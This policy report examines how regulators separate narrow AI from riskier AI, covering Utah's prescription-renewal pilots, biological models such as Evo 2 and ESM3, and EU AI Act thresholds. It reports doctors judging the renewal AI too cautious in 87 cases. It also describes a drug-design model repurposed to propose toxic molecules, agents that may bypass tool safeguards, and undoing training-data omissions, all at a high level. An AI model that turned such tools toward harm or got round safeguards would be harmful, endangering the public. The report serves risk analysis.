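| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The doctors therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In its application, Doctronic had cited a study, co-written by its founders, in which the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The two figures measure different tasks, but the gap is a good reason to have doctors check the early cases. If Utah had relied on that study and skipped the first stage, about 65 in every 1,000 patients would have received a renewal that a doctor wanted to look into first.

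In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the pilot agreement only after the fact and asking the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the patients already in the pilot, but it didn't address the worry about the later stages, in which the AI would act first.

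### From renewals to new prescriptions

In its application, Doctronic called renewals an "ideal starting point" and suggested that its AI could go on to manage chronic conditions. Utah has since widened what AI may do, though so far the new permissions have gone to other companies. Legion Health received permission to renew psychiatric medicines. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced in October 2026. August AI can renew medicines for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness can use AI to plan pelvic-floor therapy. Nolla Health's AI can diagnose mild to moderate acne from photographs of the face and write a new prescription.

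| Company | What the AI may do | Cases doctors check before release | Agreement with doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common medicines | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per group of medicines | No figure in the original contract |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric medicines | 250 requests | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe eight acne creams and gels | 100 patients | At least 95%, with no missed safety stop |

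Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, had warned of this kind of scope creep. According to TechTarget, she compared the pilot to a camel's nose in a tent and asked for someone to be "firmly holding the reins when the camel emerges". Utah officials have since listed her among their advisers.

The dates support Mello's concern. Nolla began prescribing on 5 October 2026, when Doctronic's first year had almost three weeks left. Doctronic's final report was due within 30 days after its agreement ended. So Utah let an AI start treatments before the state had the full results on whether an AI could safely continue them. It did have Doctronic's monthly reports, but those mostly covered a period when doctors were checking every case.

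Nolla also seems to face a lower standard of proof than Legion. It needs less agreement with doctors, and doctors check 100 patients in advance instead of 250. By the same statistical rule, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3% even if none occurred in those 100 cases. It makes sense to demand less proof where a mistake does less harm. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) lists redness, dryness and peeling as the likely side effects of acne creams, and a bad reaction to a psychiatric drug can be far worse. The more important test of Nolla's approval as a precedent will come if a company asks to start patients on riskier drugs and offers Nolla's thresholds as the model.

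In other respects Utah became stricter. Nolla met the licensing board before it got permission, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Two independent doctors must approve each early prescription. Utah also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and began an independent evaluation of the pilot. The state says outside evaluators will vet future proposals. None of this was in place when Doctronic started, and much of it addresses criticism of that pilot.

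The later contracts also specify a result that would block the next stage. The French surveillance trial never did. Doctronic's 91% would fall below the threshold for either Legion or Nolla. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful doctors differ on one case in ten, an AI can meet a high threshold such as 98% agreement only if the cases are unusually easy or the reviewer tends to approve whatever it recommends.

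The evidence from Utah so far fits the learning account better than the claim that precedent lowers the standard of proof. But learning and widening can happen together, and the lessons have mostly been about how to run the next pilot. By the time of the slides, the office had about 40 new proposals to consider. The permissions can also last longer than they first appeared to, because Doctronic's original contract allowed one extension of up to 12 months and the office now says it may grant up to two.

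### Did other states follow?

Other governments have moved in the same direction, but some started before Utah, so its renewals pilot can't have caused their efforts. Texas, Arizona and Delaware already had similar schemes for suspending rules, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the federal SANDBOX Act in September 2025, a month before Utah signed with Doctronic. The bill would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

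Its influence on later proposals is more plausible. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho had introduced bills to license AI medical services, though it is unclear whether they relied on Utah's example. Doctronic has also been promoting the idea. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the company's founders were in talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri when the pilot launched. A company can pitch to a new state much more easily when it already has a working product and a signed agreement with another state.

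The pilot may also have affected the FDA's role. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency said in January that the matter fell outside its purview, and by July had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. Some experts think Doctronic's software needs federal authorisation because it directly affects medical decisions. If the FDA continues to leave such systems to the states, a company could get an AI into medical practice with only a state's permission, without using the 510(k) route.

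### Has a narrow clearance helped a general-purpose model?

There is no clear case of a narrow clearance helping a general-purpose model gain approval for general medical use. Aidoc has come closest. In 2025 it announced FDA clearance for a rib-fracture alert built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Aidoc had been making narrow alerts for years, so the new product fitted a familiar category. But the FDA cleared only the alert, and Aidoc needs clearance for each further medical use of the model.

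Doctronic started with a broad system and then obtained a narrow permission for it. Its chatbot was already discussing all kinds of health problems with the public, but the contract limits the suspension of rules to prescription renewals. The permission still lets the company build a record of real medical decisions, which it could use to argue for a wider permission. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he hopes the AI will eventually order tests and analyse the results.

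Utah is considering going much further than approving one task at a time. The slides for the medical board include an option to license an AI somewhat as the state licenses a physician, with an FDA evaluation, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. An AI with such a licence might be allowed to practise across a whole field of medicine. The companies in the pilots would be well placed to apply because they would already have months of supervised decisions to show the state.

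## Can a beneficial narrow model be turned to harm?

A company that wants its AI to prescribe more drugs in Utah has to ask the state first, but someone who wants to use a scientific model for harm won't ask for permission. They could use the model almost as it is, train it further to do something new, or use only its method to build a different model. A developer can stop outsiders from running or retraining a model by keeping it private, but outsiders can still use the method if the developer has published it.

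### The drug-design experiment

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes them as saying of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us".

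The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally penalizing predicted toxicity. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues rewarded predicted toxicity instead. The software proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some with higher predicted toxicity than an existing nerve agent. Urbina said the run felt no different from the company's ordinary work.

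The reversal was easy because the software already needed information about toxicity to do its normal job. A route planner that helps cyclists avoid hills needs data on where the hills are, so it could also find the steepest way across town. A drug company can't fix this by removing the toxicity data, because the software would then propose more drugs that harm patients.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design for cancer, explains that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the system, not that the 40,000 proposed molecules were toxic. The researchers who ran the experiment didn't make or test any of the molecules, and they were so uneasy about the results that they didn't even use a computer to narrow down the list. So nobody knows how many of the molecules would be stable, possible to make, or as poisonous as the software predicted. If nine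 out of ten predictions were wrong, 4,000 toxic molecules would remain, but no one could identify them without laboratory work. The experiment also didn't address how an attacker would deliver a poison.

Outside experts interpreted this differently. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, things that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown it would help produce a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

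Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* argues that the obstacles that slow drug companies, such as unstable molecules and difficult manufacturing, would also slow poisoners. AI hasn't removed those obstacles even for companies with large budgets and legal access to materials. This is a good argument against expecting a sudden flood of new weapons, but a poisoner can skip some of the slowest parts of drug development because a poison doesn't have to be safe for patients or get through clinical trials.

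An attacker may also have no use for a new poison. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, doubted that bad actors would find the further work worth the trouble. If existing poisons are good enough, the software adds little to the chance of an attack even if many of its predictions are right, and only that added chance matters for the slippery-slope test.

Four years later, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took the experiment seriously but did not treat it as proof of a new weapon. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the OPCW's scientific advisers, concludes that some configurations of such models can reduce the expertise people need to explore dangerous chemicals. The advisers also want to use the same kind of software to identify threats that existing controls might miss. A government that refused to permit such software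 would lose this defensive use as well as the new medicines.

The software's own developers reversed the scoring, which they could do because they had access to its code. An outsider who could only send requests to the company's server would have found this much harder, provided the server refused requests for toxic molecules. This is why the researchers suggested that other developers offer their models through a controlled interface and release the code only on request.

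### Leaving data out of training

Someone who can download a model may be able to change what it does by training it further. Scientists get many of the benefits the same way. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes the usual two stages of training. First, a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of DNA by filling in missing pieces or predicting the next letter. Researchers then fine-tune it on labelled examples for a particular task, such as finding the stretches of DNA that control a gene. Fine-tuning needs much less data than the first stage because the model has already learned the general patterns.

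Evo 2 is a large model of this kind. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the developers trained the model on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, from all domains of life. They left out viruses that can infect human cells, hoping this would make the model less useful to anyone who wanted to design such a virus.

The omission had the intended effect on the model as released. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) report in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that the omission made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. According to BioNews, the model produced only random DNA when researchers asked for the sequences of such viruses.

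Other developers have taken similar precautions. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, filtered viral sequences out of the training data for its open version. Google DeepMind blocked predictions for certain viral proteins on its AlphaFold 3 website. Filtering the training data also affects copies of the model that people download, whereas a website block affects only people who have to use the website.

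*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the later tests, which suggest that people can partly undo such omissions. An official who approves an open model because of what its developers left out should therefore also ask for evidence about modified versions.

Leaving out data on human viruses also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines or track outbreaks. Some models can't work without viral data, such as Protein Set Transformer, which is designed for studying viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans.

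Bloomfield and colleagues would rather control the most worrying new data before AI developers can get it. They propose five levels of restriction, with the vast majority of biological data at the lowest level, open to anyone. Approved researchers could still work with restricted data under supervision, and governments would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

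The scheme assumes, as its designers acknowledge, that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability. If future models can acquire the same abilities from large amounts of unrestricted data, the levels will have to change. Restrictions set too low would then give false reassurance, while wider ones would hinder far more ordinary research.

### Why a credit scorer has to be rebuilt

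Many narrow models are much harder to repurpose than Evo 2. A simple credit scorer takes a fixed list of facts about a person, such as income, debts and missed payments, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability that the person will fail to repay a loan. During training, the developers adjust the weights until the probabilities match what happened to past borrowers.

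Suppose the bank now wants to detect forged signatures. The scorer cannot take an image as input, and its only output is a probability of default. Its weight for a missed payment does not help in judging handwriting. The bank would have to collect genuine and forged signatures, label them and train another model.

Even a closely related task can require new training. If the bank wants to predict which customers will close their accounts, it could use the same facts about each customer. But a customer who always repays on time may be the most likely to leave for a better offer, so the old weights would be wrong. The bank would need to fit the weights again, using records of who had left.

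The difference is what the model learned in training. A credit scorer has learned one relationship between a short list of facts and one outcome. Evo 2 has learned patterns that are useful for many questions about DNA, including some its developers never thought of. The older video software that Stanley describes is closer to the credit scorer, and the vision-language models that replaced it are closer to Evo 2.

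A narrow model has to be rebuilt to gain new abilities, but people can use its existing abilities for other purposes without rebuilding it. A landlord, for example, can use credit scores to choose tenants without changing the scorer. Somebody could also train a different model on a bank's records to work out which customers are ill or about to divorce. A regulator who wants to keep a credit scorer to its original purpose therefore has to watch who receives the scores and the data.

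### How methods for narrow tasks became general

A method can spread even if nobody gets access to the model it was invented for. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 as a way to translate text, and tested it mainly on English to German and French.

Earlier translation programs mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer instead compares every word with the others at once. Take the sentence "The guard lifted the bag because it was ticking." For the word "it", the model calculates how relevant each of the other words is and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then mixes the information from all the words in those proportions. If "bag" had a weight of 0.7, "guard" 0.1 and the remaining words 0.2 between them, the model's representation of "it" would come mostly from "bag". The model repeats this process through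 many layers, and training improves the weights.

This calculation works on any series of items, including pieces of words, patches of a picture or the amino acids in a protein. *Decoding viral protein sequences by large language models* describes how biologists adapted the transformer to DNA and proteins. Proteins are closely analogous to text because each is a chain of amino acids that scientists write as a string of letters. *Microbial diversity as a foundation for biological AI* explains that progress depended on representing biological sequences in much the same way as written language.

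Game-playing programs became general through deliberate steps. AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Over the next few years, DeepMind removed the parts of the method that depended on Go.

| System | First announced | What DeepMind supplied | What the method could learn to play |
|---|---|---|---|
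| AlphaGo | 2016 | The rules of Go, expert knowledge about positions and records of human games | Go |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | The rules of each game | Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess |
| MuZero | 2019 | The positions or screens, the available moves and the results, but not the rules | The same three games and 57 Atari video games |

AlphaZero began with random moves. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a search program used both to look ahead. The network then trained on the results of the searches and the games. Since this process needed no human games, DeepMind could use it for any board game with known rules. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so it could plan in games without being given the rules. In 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaTensor, which adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways of multiplying grids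 of numbers.

Each trained system could still be very narrow. DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, so the copy trained on chess couldn't play Go. If a government had permitted AlphaGo on condition that nobody used it for anything except Go, DeepMind could have obeyed that condition and still developed AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaTensor. Researchers could likewise take a method they invented for a medicine-only AI and use it to build AIs for other purposes.

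This history doesn't show that permitting translation software led to chatbots. No regulator had to approve the transformer, and many researchers were looking for better ways to process language. If Google's team hadn't been working on translation, someone might have found a similar design while working on speech or web search. Translation and Go probably sped up progress by giving researchers a clear measure of success and companies a reason to pay for the work.

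To block this route, a government would have to restrict research on harmless tasks, and it would struggle to choose which research to restrict. Researchers often plan to extend a new method to other uses, as the transformer's inventors did in 2017 when they said they would apply it to images, audio and video, but most new methods don't go on to change the field. An official who tried to stop all the promising ones would block much useful work, probably including better translation, to prevent uses that another country's researchers might develop anyway.

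### How much danger do biological tools add?

A model that someone could misuse may still add little to the risk of an attack. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the AI tools then available for biology posed little immediate danger. They knew of no one who had used such a tool to cause real harm.

One of their reasons was that the tools were less capable than their reputation suggested. For example, researchers designing drugs got worse results from protein structures predicted by AlphaFold than from structures measured in experiments. Biological data is also expensive to produce, and much of it is private, which could make progress slow and uneven. A design on a computer can't hurt anyone until people turn it into something physical. That requires materials, laboratories and tacit knowledge, the practical skill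 that people learn by doing the work and can't easily write down.

Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study all the steps in an attack and to compare an AI tool with what people could already do without it. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to permit a tool. They also write that dismissing the risk from future models would be irresponsible.

The lack of known misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds. Attacks of this kind are rare with or without AI, and someone preparing one would try to hide it. By the same statistical rule that applied to Utah's first 250 patients, five years without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average rate above about 0.6 attacks a year. A far lower rate would still be alarming if one attack could start a pandemic.

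Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) are more worried in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgements subjective and don't quantify them. They also think EU law barely regulates ESM3. They attribute to Peppin and colleagues the view that a tool matters only if it affects the whole chain of steps by itself. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues make the weaker request that researchers study the whole chain.

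Several small improvements can add up because an attacker has to succeed at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven steps has a 50% chance of success and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises the chance at four of the steps to 60%, the total roughly doubles to 0.5³ × 0.6⁴, or about 1.6%, even though no step has become easy.

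Now suppose that one of the steps the tool doesn't affect has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The overall chance doubles again, from about 1.6 in 100,000 to about 3.2 in 100,000, but it is still tiny because the hardest step is as hard as before. Qureshi and colleagues could therefore be right that easing several steps matters, and Peppin and colleagues could also be right that laboratory work keeps the danger low.

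The number of people who might try also matters. Qureshi and colleagues rely on an earlier argument by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, which assumes that weak groups far outnumber strong ones. If so, a tool that makes an attack slightly easier could make many more groups capable of carrying one out. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how many of these groups want to carry out a biological attack, and hardly anyone has good data on that.

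An increase of 1.6 in 100,000 could still matter if the harm is a pandemic. But these probabilities are made up, and real steps aren't independent, since a group skilled enough for one difficult step is probably better at the others too. The calculation shows what researchers would need to measure, but a regulator can't use it to decide whether to permit ESM3.

### What changed by 2026

AI tools for biology have become more numerous and more capable since Peppin and colleagues wrote their review. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports 1,107 of them across 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

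Assessors examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of these were fully open-source. If both percentages refer to the same 57 tools, as seems likely, 13 had high misuse potential and 8 of those were fully open-source. A regulator could examine that many individually. But only 3% of 375 surveyed tools, about 11, had any safeguards. These figures describe potential misuse and don't count actual cases.

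There is also more reason now to think the tools work. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper from June 2026, describes how models increasingly replace laboratory trial and error with predictions. Researchers have used genomic language models to help create new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses could be useful in medicine, but the work raised concerns that someone might try a similar approach with viruses dangerous to people. Success with one kind of virus doesn't show that the approach would work for another, but it makes it harder to dismiss these tools as too unreliable to matter.

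General-purpose AI could make these narrow tools easier to use. Many require a specialist to choose the right tool, prepare the data and interpret the results. AI agents are general-purpose models that can plan a task and operate other software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that agents may take over some of the specialist's work. The brief cites a June 2026 assessment by the research organisation RAND, in which agents could already do some initial work in selecting and operating biological tools.

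This weakens Peppin and colleagues' argument that only sophisticated users could get much out of biological tools. It does less to weaken their argument about physical work, because an agent that can run a program may still be unable to give someone the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Automated laboratories that people operate remotely could also reduce that obstacle, though the OPCW report found that they were still most common in advanced research.

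An approval can therefore become riskier even if neither the tool nor its permission changes. Suppose an official approved a protein-design tool in 2023, partly because only a few thousand specialists could use it. That reason no longer holds if a general-purpose agent can now operate the tool for anyone who asks. The official may not find out, because the tool's developer has released no update. The official would have to review the approval when agents improve as well as when the tool does.

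The Frontier Model Forum's brief also mentions experimental work suggesting that safeguards built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because agents may bypass them. It recommends protections across the agent, the tool and the services around them. The Forum doesn't regard every biological tool as a serious concern, and its brief focuses on tools that help people design or modify biological material, with much less attention to those that classify samples or check their quality. Both groups include narrow AI, so a regulator who asked only whether a tool was narrow would treat them alike.

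## Can regulators separate narrow AI from riskier AI in advance?

If the word "narrow" doesn't separate harmless tools from dangerous ones, a regulator needs another test, preferably one that works before anyone is hurt. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why that is difficult. As he put it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). In 1908, for example, a government could easily have changed the design of cars, but nobody could have predicted how much they would pollute the air. By the time a technology's effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

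The city with the bag detector faces Collingridge's dilemma. Before the stadium installs the software, the city can easily write almost any condition into the permit, but it can only guess what the police will ask for later. In five years it will know, but by then the police may have planned their match-day staffing around the alerts, which would make new conditions harder to impose.

The dilemma is worse for some technologies than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies can pose familiar dangers. Regulators can predict the effects of a new engine's exhaust, for example, because the chemistry is already known. Nuclear power stations are harder to analyse, but there are few of them and experts run them, so governments can insist on several layers of protection. The article finds that governments have had more trouble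 with risks that depend on how people and politicians respond to an invention, and with capabilities that are widely spread and poorly defined.

Some narrow AI systems are easier to assess in advance than others. Utah knew what to check for in its prescription-renewal AI because doctors have understood the harm from wrongly renewed prescriptions for decades. A bag detector is harder to assess because whether it leads to mass tracking depends on future police chiefs and legislators. A protein-design model is also hard to assess because nobody can list everything it might help someone make.

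A regulator could sort AI systems by their intended purpose, their capabilities, the amount of computation used to train them, or their training data. Any of these rules can be under-inclusive, missing dangerous systems, or over-inclusive, catching harmless ones.

### Sorting by intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, states this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act bans a few uses and classifies others as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep detailed records and make human oversight possible. The Act places few requirements on most other systems.

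The Act can classify two almost identical pieces of software differently because they have different purposes. A system that judges whether someone is creditworthy is high-risk, but one that detects financial fraud is not. Both might analyse the same bank records with the same kind of model, so regulators could not tell which is high-risk by testing the software alone.

The weakness is that customers can ignore the stated purpose. Article 25 of the Act deals with this by moving the legal duties to whoever changes that purpose. Suppose the football club buys the bag detector and adapts it to recognise banned fans by their faces. Remote face recognition is on the high-risk list, so the club legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to do the same testing and record-keeping as a face-recognition company. The original supplier normally has to help by providing technical information,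 unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

Article 25 works well against open repurposing, because nobody can use the approval of a bag detector as cover for a face-recognition system. It works less well against gradual change, because it shifts the duties only if the new purpose makes the system high-risk. If a club starts using its bag-detection software to measure queues at the bars, and then to find fans who are standing around for no clear reason, the purpose has changed twice, perhaps without either new use being on the high-risk list. Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the change, and a person who repurposes a system to design a poison won't register as a provider.

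### Models without a purpose

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, legislators had to decide how to regulate a product that could write a recipe, a contract or a computer program, and so had no single purpose they could look up on a list.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why laws written for narrow AI don't fit general-purpose models. The developer of a hiring tool usually knows what the tool is for and often builds it with the customer, so both can foresee most of the harm it might do. The developer of a general-purpose model trains it first, and thousands of other companies then find uses for it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a New Mexico bill that would require disclosure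 of the data sources and factors behind an AI's output. A bank could disclose these for a credit scorer with twenty inputs, but the requirement would make little sense for a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet.

The final AI Act therefore has a second set of rules for general-purpose models, whatever they are used for. Providers must document these models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, including the risk that the model will help someone develop weapons.

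Many narrow products now come under both sets of rules. Suppose a supplier makes the bag detector by fine-tuning a vision-language model. The city's permit covers only the detector, but the general model remains on its developer's servers, or on a public website if the developer has released it. Another company could turn that model into a loitering detector the next day. Wang and colleagues count a model as general-purpose even after fine-tuning for one task, because it keeps the broad abilities it learned earlier.

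If the city withdrew the permit, it would remove the detector but leave the general model untouched. With older video software, which could recognise only a fixed set of objects, withdrawing the product would remove nearly everything the model could do. But the city's permit didn't create the general model, so in the slippery-slope test the city should count only the danger its permit adds, such as the money and experience it gives the supplier, and not everything the general model could do.

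### How general is a protein model?

The second set of rules works only if officials can tell which models are general-purpose. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems. It doesn't specify how many tasks a model must perform or how different they must be. An introductory passage adds that a model with at least a billion parameters should count if its developers trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and self-supervision means the model learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data.

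In 2025 the Commission published guidelines with a more definite test. A model is probably general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need just over three years to reach 10²³.

The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thought no other kind of output gave a model such a wide range of abilities. Under its guidelines, models for playing chess or modelling the weather don't count as general-purpose, even if they use a great deal of computation. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

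The protein-design model ESM3 is hard to classify. It can complete a partial protein, predict its shape, describe its function or propose a new protein that meets several requirements at once. Qureshi and colleagues argue that these could amount to a wide range of distinct tasks, and that other software can easily build on the results. Even the smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the one billion mentioned in the Act. But all of its tasks concern proteins, and it neither reads nor writes human language. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines exclude it.

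The Act lets the Commission declare that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk even if it used little computation. The Commission can consider whether the model works with biological sequences, so the legislators evidently had biology in mind. However, most biological models don't count as general-purpose because they fail the language test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading scientific report, counts even AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, so the Commission could treat a model as narrow when the report would classify it as general-purpose.

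### A number in the wrong row

Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest ESM3 passes the Commission's compute test easily, because its developers trained it with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On their account, only the lack of human language keeps it out. But Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, the paper that introduced ESM3, give that figure for the largest version, and so does the developer's own announcement, EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*. The paper lists these figures:

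| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 6.72 × 10²⁰ or 2.7 × 10²¹, depending on the training run | 0.7% or 2.7% | Yes, an open version |
| 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | 25% | No |
| 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 10.7 times | No |

A rough calculation confirms this. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a small unit of data. The largest ESM3 model has 98.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 1.8 trillion tokens, so training should have taken about 6 × 98.5 billion × 1.8 trillion, or 1.06 × 10²⁴, operations. A model with 1.4 billion parameters would need about 127 trillion tokens to reach the same total. The longest run that Hayes and colleagues list for that size used about 320 billion tokens.

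The correction changes what the EU would have to do. Qureshi and colleagues were most worried about the small version of ESM3, because anyone can download it and run it without supervision. One of their proposals is to drop the language requirement from the guidelines, but with the correct figures that would cover only the largest version, which users can access only through an interface with safety filters. Some of their other proposals could still cover the small version. The Commission could replace the language requirement with a test of how many tasks a model can perform within one field, provided it also dropped the compute test for such models. It could also declare ESM3 general-purpose under the Act's own definition, or legislators could amend the Act so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose to be classified as posing systemic risk.

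The Commission's guidelines exclude the small open version, Biohub's *esm3-sm-open-v1*, because of its size and because it doesn't produce human language. Neither fact shows that it is safe, but excluding it may not be a serious mistake. Hayes and colleagues found that larger versions were better at solving the hardest design problems, and the open version's model card says its developers removed data related to viruses. Someone would need to test the model to know whether it deserves stricter rules.

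### Sorting by what a model can do

A regulator could instead test for the dangerous ability directly. Part of this is straightforward for a narrow system. The city could show the bag detector 1,000 video clips, half of them with an unattended bag, and count its mistakes. Wang and colleagues explain that such tests have a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and that a second tester can repeat them. The tests would measure how well the software finds bags, but they wouldn't rule out other abilities.

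Testing a general-purpose model is much harder than testing a narrow one because nobody can list every task it might perform. The result also depends on how much effort testers make. Testers usually limit the computing power an AI agent can use on a task, according to *More compute, more capability*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. When the institute raised the limits, the agents solved harder problems. It had suggested in March 2026 that modest limits make models look less capable at cyber tasks than they are. If a regulator permits a model because it failed a hacking test with a budget of $50, a criminal willing to spend $5,000 may get it to succeed.

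Tests of this kind also come late, because developers have to train a model before anyone can test it. If they release an open model before testing it, nobody can recall the copies after a bad result. Testing reduces the Collingridge problem compared with waiting for an actual attack, but doesn't eliminate it.

Wang and colleagues also object that a model's effects depend on who uses it and how. They criticise SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because it would have made developers assess whether a model could cause critical harm before anyone knew how people would use it. This objection is strong if the harm is unfair hiring, since one employer might let the model reject applicants while another uses it to correct spelling. It is weaker if the model can help someone design a pathogen, because that ability is worrying even if almost every user is a hospital.

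### Sorting by training compute

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start training, unlike its capability. Compute is also a single number, so two regulators should get the same answer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would notify the regulator, and further tests would decide whether the model needs any restrictions. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the filter catches some harmless models, because they would pass the later tests.

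The EU uses a threshold this way, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a hundred times the figure in the Commission's test for whether a model is general-purpose. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Regulators could still examine that many, though they would probably need more staff than for ten or twenty.

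A compute threshold is more misleading if it misses dangerous models, and such misses have become more likely. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* explains that when legislators drafted the AI Act, 90–99% of a model's training compute went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. More pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also gain a lot of capability by training small models on the output of larger ones, generating artificial training data, or rewarding a model for solving problems step by step. Regulators often don't count the computation behind these methods.

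AI companies have since published their own figures. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Under his proposal, companies wouldn't cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

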